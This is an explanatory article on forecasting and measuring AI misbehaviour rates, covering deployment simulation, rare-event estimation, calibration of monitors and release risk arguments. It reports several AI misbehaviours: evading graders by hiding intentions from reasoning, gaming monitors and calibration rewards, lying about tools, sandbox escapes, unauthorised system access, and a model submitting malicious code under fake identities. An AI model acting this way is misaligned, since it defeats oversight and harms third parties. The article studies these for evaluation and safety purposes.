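To find out what went wrong, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Since the model and the kind of conversation are the same, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates must come from the simulation or from chance. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect that they ran the model differently from how ChatGPT runs it, a difference they have since fixed.

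Tool results are harder to reproduce, because a web search or an edit to a file depends on the state of the world at that moment. For coding agents, OpenAI now has a language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. Another model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% for a basic imitation.

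By July 2026, OpenAI had improved its simulation method so much that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. For the GPT-5.6 card, it instead simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, and the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests the simulation but can't reveal errors caused by users changing how they use a new model.

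The forecast and the outcome also share a grader, so they can match while both are wrong. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5 of every 100,000 answers, and the grader catches all 5 but wrongly flags 30 others. The forecast and the measured outcome would both be 35 per 100,000, seven times the true rate. OpenAI says that its grader for fabricated facts is known to raise more false alarms than others. Graders also rely on a model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, so a model that kept its intentions out of that reasoning would lower both the forecast and the measured outcome. The forecasts are at best calibrated to the grader's labels, and checking them against the true rate would require human labels.

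### Public conversations and the agreement with Petri

Because outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

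Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked at where WildChat fails. Its conversations are mostly short, and few resemble the work of today's agents. For six behaviours linked to such work, including lying about tools and calculator hacking, they report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. This figure is hard to interpret because the same article gives an average error of only 3.6-fold for all eight misaligned behaviours, including these six. The two figures must use different measures. It is still plausible that errors are larger for the agentic behaviours.

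Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to rank 15 models from several companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with Petri scores from Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Petri is another Anthropic tool that, like Bloom, uses one model to provoke misbehaviour and another to judge it. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

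This is surprising, since WildChat consists of everyday questions and Petri targets deception, sabotage of oversight and other serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Everyday answers may reflect a general tendency towards safety that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may largely reflect common failings, such as made-up facts and too much compliance, in which case both tests measure general quality and neither provides much evidence about rare, serious behaviour.

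The correlation can't show whether the tests measure the same thing, because two tests of different things will rank models in the same order if both things improve with each generation. Leike's scores show that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025. Suppose each new model invents fewer facts than the last and also sabotages oversight less often, for unrelated reasons. A test of invented facts and a test of sabotage would then have a rank correlation of 1. If a developer next trained a model only to stop inventing facts, the first score would improve and the second would not. Training of this kind would be a much better way to find out whether two tests measure the same thing than adding more models to the ranking.

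Another result fits the second explanation slightly better. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models on each behaviour separately, WildChat's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.57 with the rankings by real rates. WildChat agreed more closely with Petri's overall score than with the individual rates it was meant to predict. However, five similar models are harder to rank than 11 models from several companies, and single behaviours give noisier rates than an overall score.

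The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

### Misbehaviour too rare to appear in a sample

If a behaviour has probability p per answer, the chance that n simulated answers contain at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in ten million answers, a simulation of one million answers has about a 10% chance of containing a case. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

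If a sample of n answers contains no cases of a misbehaviour, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For a sample of 100,000, that is 3 in 100,000, which would allow up to 30,000 failures daily at a billion answers a day. This limit holds only if the grader or auditor would have noticed a case. Williams and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate above roughly 3 in 100,000, assuming that their auditor finds anything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The evidence that it can find new behaviours is a single example, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

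One way to measure rarer events is to make them common and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely it was under the original model compared with the altered one:

estimate = (1/k) Σ harmful(x_i) × P_original(x_i) / P_altered(x_i),

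where k is the number of answers and harmful(x_i) is 1 if answer x_i is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose half of 500 answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model. The estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would have found nothing 95% of the time. In tests on small open models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same estimates.

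Rare behaviour can also change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. When they counted only each model's most likely answer, both models complied with 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling, Llama looked safer than Qwen until about 1,000 answers per request. After 10,000 answers per request, however, Llama had complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests and Qwen with 63.9%. A developer therefore can't rely on a ranking based on a few answers to determine which model is safer against a persistent user.

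Misbehaviour triggered by rare prompts is a separate problem, because most users never send those prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest values. They assume that the logarithm of the highest p moves toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest p is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4, so it should reach −2.67 for 10,000 prompts and −1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

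Small errors grow quickly in such a forecast. If the second value were 10⁻⁴·⁵, the same calculation would give 0.3%. Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecast assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, only more of them. This assumption fails if attackers adapt to a new model or new tools let the model do things no earlier prompt asked for.

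Nobody has yet shown that estimates remain accurate for much rarer events in a large chatbot. Wu and Hilton started this work in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using small models for which they could establish the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu continued it in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their method splits a very unlikely event into a chain of likelier steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion could be nine steps in a row, each with a probability of one in ten.

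They found that the best method depends on which errors matter more. Their own method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more, as they might for someone checking a model for catastrophic failures.

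## Turning a good ranking into calibrated values

Taking the square root of the squared signal restores the true probabilities, but choosing that correction requires knowing how the signal was distorted. Developers normally have to estimate the correction from labelled items. Methods for doing this differ in how flexible the correction can be. More flexible methods need more labels, and some methods make the ranking worse.

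### Logistic and temperature scaling

Platt scaling, from 1999, starts with the log-odds of a score s, z = log(s / (1 − s)), and fits

q = σ(a · z + b).

This is logistic regression with one input. The number a stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and b moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling has no b and divides the log-odds by a number T, so q = σ(z / T). A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them away from it.

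The table shows both applied to the squared signal on the 1,000 transcripts of the running example. The last column shows binning, which replaces each score with the share of harmful items in its band. The bands here are 0.2 wide.

| True share harmful | Squared signal | Temperature (T = 2.2) | Platt (a = 0.62, b = 0.69) | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
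| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0.121 | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.73 |

Temperature scaling on a single score always keeps the order. Platt scaling keeps it if a is positive and reverses it if a is negative, which happens when the signal ranks the labelled items backwards, as some deception probes do. Binning has a perfect ECE here, but it gives the same value to four groups whose true risks differ by up to a factor of 15. With narrow bands, it can also reverse the order of groups if a band with few items contains fewer positives than the band below it.

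Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, so the most dangerous group stays below 0.5 even though its true share is 0.60. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows how much this limit matters for models that state high confidence but are usually wrong. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of a set of science questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.687. The best temperature reduced the ECE to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

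Temperature scaling works much better on the raw outputs of image classifiers with many possible answers, where a high temperature can lower confidence to far below one half. For one network with 100 classes, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports an ECE of 16.5% before correction, 1.3% with temperature scaling and 5.0% with isotonic regression, a more flexible method.

### Isotonic regression by hand

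Isotonic regression looks for the values g(s) that minimise

Σ (y_i − g(s_i))²,

where y_i is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, on the condition that g never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with the outcomes themselves, in order of score. Whenever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it keeps going until nothing falls. Here it is on eight labelled transcripts:

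| Score | Outcome | First pooling | Second pooling | Third pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The harmful transcript scored 0.10 comes before a harmless one scored 0.20, so both get a value of 0.50. That is higher than the label of 0 for the transcript scored 0.35, so it joins the pool, which now has three transcripts, one of them harmful. The transcripts scored 0.50 and 0.70 then form a second pool. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the method as binning with bands learned from the data.

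Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two items, but it does create ties. Eight different scores have become four values. In Shen's tests, it reduced the number of confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases.

The labels used for fitting make the result look better than it is. The AUROC of the eight transcripts rises from 0.75 to 0.84 because pairs in the wrong order have become ties. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one, so the area under it can't shrink. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) shows that the calibration error on these labels is always zero. We can't learn much about new transcripts from either figure. The claim that anything above 0.85 is certainly harmful rests on two items,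 and only fresh labels can test it.

More flexible methods often do worse when labels are limited. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared them on the stated confidence of small language models, fitting on half of the data and testing on the rest:

| Model and questions | Raw ECE | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
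| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |

On MMLU, binning made calibration worse than no correction at all.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) objects that Platt scaling squeezed most scores into a narrow range near the base rate, although with 1,000 labels per dataset it often cut the error from above 0.400 to below 0.030. The paper prefers temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking. But Platt scaling also preserves the ranking when a is positive, and calibrated probabilities should fall in a narrow range when the score carries little information about the outcome.

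### Why a temperature can reorder items

When a model chooses among several options, developers usually apply the temperature to all of them and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. This keeps the order of the options within each question, but it can change which questions have the most confident answers. Suppose a model gives its three options 0.60, 0.40 and 0 on question A, and 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 on question B, so its confidence is slightly higher on B. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root before rescaling, which lowers the top option to 0.55 on A and 0.47 on B. Confidence drops further on B because two other options have nonzero probability there, compared with one on A.

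In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was overconfident when picking a puzzle piece out of 24 from a person's description. Over 554 placements, its average confidence was 97% and its accuracy was 53%. Scaling with a temperature of 16.5, fitted on separate data, cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157, while the AUROC fell slightly from 0.644 to 0.623.

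The drop in AUROC could easily be chance (p = 0.46), but the order did change. Kendall's tau between the old and new confidences was 0.52, so about a quarter of the pairs switched order. Part of this comes from missing data. The researchers could see only the 20 likeliest tokens and gave every piece not among them the same low score, so the new confidence also depends on how many pieces were among the 20. Platt scaling applied only to the confidence in the chosen piece would have kept the order.

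The problem disappears with two options because each has only one alternative. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) varied the temperature on yes-or-no answers, and the ECE changed while the AUROC stayed nearly constant.

### How many labels it takes

If a share p of the items in a band are positive, n random labels estimate that share with a 95% margin of about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

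If a band's true share is 30%, estimating it with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 320 labels from that band. Platt scaling needs fewer labels in total because it fits the same two parameters to all the scores, but it assumes the shape of the curve.

A margin of 5 points is too wide to be useful for rare harms. The next table uses a margin of one fifth of the true rate, for example 0.8% to 1.2% when the rate is 1%.

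| True rate | Labels needed | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 220 | 67 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96,000 | 96 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 | 96 |

The number of positives hardly changes below 1%. What grows is the number of harmless items someone has to read to find them.

Often the sample contains no positives at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is where the 95% limit of 3/n for simulated answers came from. The highest rate that still gives it a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

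p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. One case in n raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

A good ranking makes positives easier to find, but it doesn't remove this limit. Suppose a team reads the 1,000 highest-scoring of a million conversations, plus 3,000 random ones from the rest, and finds nothing harmful in the 3,000. The upper limit on the harmful rate in the rest is then 3/3,000, so the rest could still contain about 1,000 harmful conversations.

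Shen's experiment shows that certifying even more moderate error rates can take many labels. It used 200 labelled questions per task to look for a confidence threshold above which a model's error rate was provably below a limit. It found one for three of 22 combinations of model and task when the limit was 20%, and for none when the limit was 10%. The best model got only about 8% of the science questions wrong, but 16 errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 12%, even before allowing for the number of thresholds tried.

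### When a fitted map stops working

| What goes wrong | Does the order survive? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New data | As far as the raw score still ranks the new items | Label a random sample of new items, then compare average probability with observed rate, and new AUROC with old |
| Groups with different offsets | Within each group, but not between groups | Draw a reliability diagram for each group |
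| A model trained against the score | Often not | Label the trained model's outputs, including those with low scores |
| Wrong labels | Yes, if label errors are equally common on all items of each true class | Have experts relabel a random sample |

All the fitting methods assume that future items resemble the labelled ones. If only the base rate changes, the correction described for guard models is enough. If all the scores shift by the same amount, as some probes' scores did, only b needs refitting. But the whole scale can change with the task. In Shen's tests, the best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 3.24 on the science questions and 57.8 on TruthfulQA.

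When groups have different offsets, the errors can cancel out in a pooled check, as they did for the detector Jev. The different offsets also distort the ranking across groups. Suppose a guard model's scores understate the odds of harm threefold in Thai and overstate them threefold in English. A Thai text that scores 0.4 then has a 67% chance of being harmful, and an English text that scores 0.6 has a 33% chance. Fitting a separate b for each language corrects both the values and the ranking.

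Training a model against a score can do worse damage. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor gives 0.90 to 1,000 transcripts, of which 900 are harmful, and 0.01 to another 9,000, of which 90 are harmful. A developer then penalises the model for high scores, and it learns to phrase the 900 harmful transcripts so that they score 0.01. Now 10% of the transcripts at 0.01 are harmful and none of those at 0.90 are, so a team that labelled only the high-scoring transcripts would wrongly conclude that the problem had been solved.

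A model can also learn to exploit a calibration reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, rewarded a small Qwen model only for a good Brier score on its own answers. The model learned to give wrong answers with near-zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to almost nothing, but a check of calibration alone would have shown little wrong.

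Wrong labels are the hardest problem to notice, because the calibration map is fitted to them. If annotators miss 20% of harmful items and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, the formula for a judge's errors gives a labeled harmful share of 0.05 + 0.75p when the true share is p. A map fitted to these labels gives 0.50 where the true share is 0.60, and 0.065 where it is 0.02. The ranking stays the same, and the ECE measured on labels from the same annotators is zero. The Rogan-Gladen correction can correct the values if someone has measured the annotators' error rates.

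A faulty answer format can have a similar effect. Shen found that one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA listed the correct answer first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would score 100%. With the answers shuffled, it would score 24.8%. A map fitted to the unshuffled questions would have overestimated any model that tended to choose the first option.

### What recalibration can't add

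Recalibration couldn't help the signal that gave every transcript 0.214. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that, for any proper score, the best possible recalibration map removes exactly the calibration error. In Murphy's split, this leaves the uncertainty minus the resolution.

That can be most of the loss. The temperature in the puzzle study improved GPT-4.1's Brier score from 0.439 to 0.271, but giving every placement a 53.4% chance of being right would have scored 0.249. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of Shen's science questions correctly, and its ECE after Platt scaling was 0.051. But its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying the questions it got wrong.

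Poelitz and colleagues also tested how a weak ranking affects people who rely on it. Participants read the model's messages and decided whether to accept each placement. When the researchers added expressions of doubt only to wrong placements, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones. When they added doubt wherever the model's own uncertainty exceeded a threshold, people accepted 50% of the wrong placements and 60% of the right ones. Recalibrating the uncertainty would not have changed these results, because a threshold adjusted to match would have flagged the same messages.

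### Order first, or training for calibration

Berta and colleagues conclude that developers should train for good order and calibrate afterwards. They found that errors in order and errors in calibration reach their minimums at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimizes neither. They propose stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest. This generally gave a lower final loss on image and tabular data, although the results on small datasets were noisy. They didn't test language models.

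The case for training directly starts from the usual reward for reasoning models, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one option is right 70% of the time and the other 30%, a model that picks the first with probability p gets an average reward of 0.3 + 0.4p, so training pushes p to 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also expects this reward to produce overconfidence, because it isn't a proper score.

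*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3 8B for content moderation on 500 labelled prompts. Reinforcement learning gave an accuracy of 88.8% and an expected calibration error of 10.7%, while ordinary supervised training, which uses the logarithmic score, gave 88.1% and 3.9%. So supervised training can make a guard model that only has to output a verdict much better calibrated, with little loss of accuracy.

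For models that reason before answering, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. The model states a confidence q along with its answer and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other datasets.

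| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, new data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, probability of the answer's words | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Usual reward, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was only slightly lower, at 62.1% against 63.0%. But the ECE of 0.03 isn't a strong argument against calibrating afterwards. The probability of the answer's words ranked the HotpotQA answers best but gave very poorly calibrated values. Platt scaling corrects this kind of problem, and Damani and colleagues didn't try it. The AUROC of 0.68 on new data is better evidence for their method, because no increasing map could have raised the other signals' AUROC to that level.

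The weight of the penalty, k, has to be chosen carefully. A model that is right with probability p and reports that probability earns p − k · p(1 − p) on average. With k = 1 this is p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more on average. With k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between zero and one half, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. When Tan and colleagues used k = 2 on a version of HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. With k = 1, accuracy stayed about the same.

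Calibrating after training seems the better default for a monitor or guard model whose scores already pass through software. It takes little compute, it can't corrupt the model's answers, and a team can refit it whenever the traffic changes. Training for calibration makes more sense when users read the stated confidence directly, or when it improves the ranking, as it did on Damani and colleagues' new data. But the ECE on that data was 0.21, so a developer who needed accurate probabilities would still have to collect labels from the new setting and fit a calibration map.

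## Release decisions based on comparison and on absolute risk

Before a release there is no real traffic from the new model to label, so a developer can't fit a calibration map for it. Developers usually defend the release in one of two other ways. They argue that the new model is no riskier than one already in use, or that its risk is below a stated level. If R is the expected harm and L the level, the two claims are

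R_new ≤ R_old (comparative) and R_new < L (absolute).

The comparative claim concerns an order and the absolute claim a value. In both, expected harm depends on at least four quantities:

R = number of uses × misbehaviour rate × harm per case × share of harm not prevented.

An absolute argument needs a figure for expected harm, or at least an upper limit. A comparative argument needs only the ratio of the new model's expected harm to the old one's, but that ratio still has to account for all four quantities that are multiplied to give expected harm. If a new model misbehaves half as often, but people use it for three times as many tasks and each failure does twice the damage, expected harm triples.

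Finding no difference between two misbehaviour rates doesn't show that they are equal. If each model fails 10 times in 10,000 answers, the 95% interval for the ratio of their rates runs from about 0.4 to 2.4, so the new model could be more than twice as bad. To rule out a ratio above 1.2, the developer would need about 230 failures from each model, or 230,000 answers each at this failure rate. Hard prompts can't show how often a model fails in actual use, but they suit comparisons. If both models failed on 5% of them, fewer than 5,000 answers each would be enough.

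### Why comparisons are often more reliable

As with judges and simulated deployments, errors that affect both models equally tend to cancel in a comparison, but an absolute claim requires knowing how many failures the test misses.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard absolute risk is to measure. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as severe. But finding all four known incidents is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents, so the true number could be about eight.

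Past benchmark results also support the use of comparisons. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by closely following the original procedure. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking barely changed. Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop to a subtle statistical bias in how the new photographs had been selected.

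Moritz Hardt has since argued that benchmarks contribute to science more through their rankings than through their scores. He and Olawale Salaudeen built ImageNot, a dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet, and found that well-known network designs trained on it from scratch ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet. But Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested classifiers on six practical datasets, including photographs from wildlife cameras, and found that higher ImageNet accuracy didn't consistently lead to better results.

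Different benchmarks often rank language models in contradictory ways, partly because developers have prepared some models better than others for a given kind of test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, and the rankings then agreed much better. This remedy doesn't work for release decisions, because a safety test has to measure the model that users will get, and extra training would change that model.

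The ImageNet networks also differed in accuracy by more than 20 points, which makes a ranking easy to reproduce. A release decision usually compares two consecutive models in a series, where a small error can reverse their order.

### What a comparison inherits

A new model that is as risky as the old one passes a comparative test, however risky the old one is. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In July, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later called this behaviour severe. The June comparison may still have been correct, because Opus 4.8 might have done the same, or an average over many behaviours may have hidden one serious weakness.

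Another release relied on the same underlying model as its reference. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards and which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. It argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new concerning alignment properties. Three weeks later, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating also covered a stronger internal model, so it wasn't simply a correction for Fable 5. But a comparison with Fable 5 could not have revealed a problem that both models shared.

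Small allowances also compound. If each release may be 1.2 times as risky as the one before, risk can rise about sixfold (1.2¹⁰) over ten releases, even though every comparison passes. Medical researchers use the term "biocreep" for a similar problem, which can arise when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last. Comparing every release with the same model limits the total rise to 1.2-fold. After a few years, however, that model may be so much weaker than new releases that the comparison omits their most dangerous abilities.

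A more capable model can pose more risk even when it behaves better. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release to date but rated its risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because it was more capable and worked with more autonomy. Ranking the models by alignment alone would have made it appear the least risky.

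Anthropic also used a continuity argument. It believed that earlier models could not have reliably concealed dangerous goals through so much use, and it had seen no warning signs. It therefore reasoned that similar training would probably produce another model without such goals. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. This is the right adjustment, since the argument depends on the new model resembling the old ones.

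### The sandbox figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

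These percentages measure the models' behaviour in the test, but for real use they support only a ranking. A few dozen scenarios per model would probably be enough to show the improvement over Mythos 5. Distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3% would take about 60,000 scenarios per model, so it is safer to treat Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as level. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the result as a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests, which is about as much as the figures support. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

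Two models that escape their sandboxes equally often can still pose different risks, because the one that is better at finding vulnerabilities could do more damage each time it escapes. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled.

Fable 5.2, the version with stricter safeguards, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally robust. The drop in blocks can't establish equal robustness, because blocks would fall if the classifiers raised fewer false alarms or if they missed more attacks. Supporting the claim requires testing both versions on the same harmful requests and comparing the share each one blocks.

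### Anthropic's "low" rating and METR's review

A rating of "low risk" names a category but gives no value for the risk, although it sounds like an absolute claim. Anthropic (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not completely negligible, and gave Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating in February 2026. The *System Card* for Sonnet 5 (2026) also rates the model's risk "very low", but adds that it was higher than for previous Sonnet models. Risk can therefore rise from one release to the next while the rating stays the same.

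Readers can't easily check a verbal risk category such as "low" either. The summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave their alignment risk as "low" until Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the main text. If each term had stood for a range of probabilities, readers would at least have known how large the correction was.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its "low" rating on several claims that are also expressed as categories. For example, it calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that Anthropic multiplies the probability of each type of misalignment by the harm it would do and the share of that harm left unmitigated.

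To multiply verbal estimates, a reader must first choose numbers for them. One reader might take "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" as 70%, which leaves a 0.3% chance of unmitigated misalignment. Another might choose 8% and 55%, which leaves 3.6%. The second figure is 12 times the first, yet both readers could call their result "low". Mowshowitz also disputes the claim about mitigation, because misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown has by definition escaped detection.

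According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims taken together implied that the risk was "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the category harder to interpret. "Low" could now describe a well-measured moderate risk, which would need better safeguards, or a tiny risk that Anthropic can't measure well, which better evidence could resolve.

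METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave "low" as their best guess of the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

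Doubt about whether the methods would detect a high risk matters more than agreement on the word "low". Suppose Anthropic's methods would lead to a rating of "low" 90% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. Someone who had considered both equally likely should be only 56% confident that the risk is low after seeing a "low" rating. The argument that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited also weakens as models become more capable, even if their alignment stays the same.

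Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their review is therefore informed criticism of Anthropic's argument, not a separate measurement of the risk.

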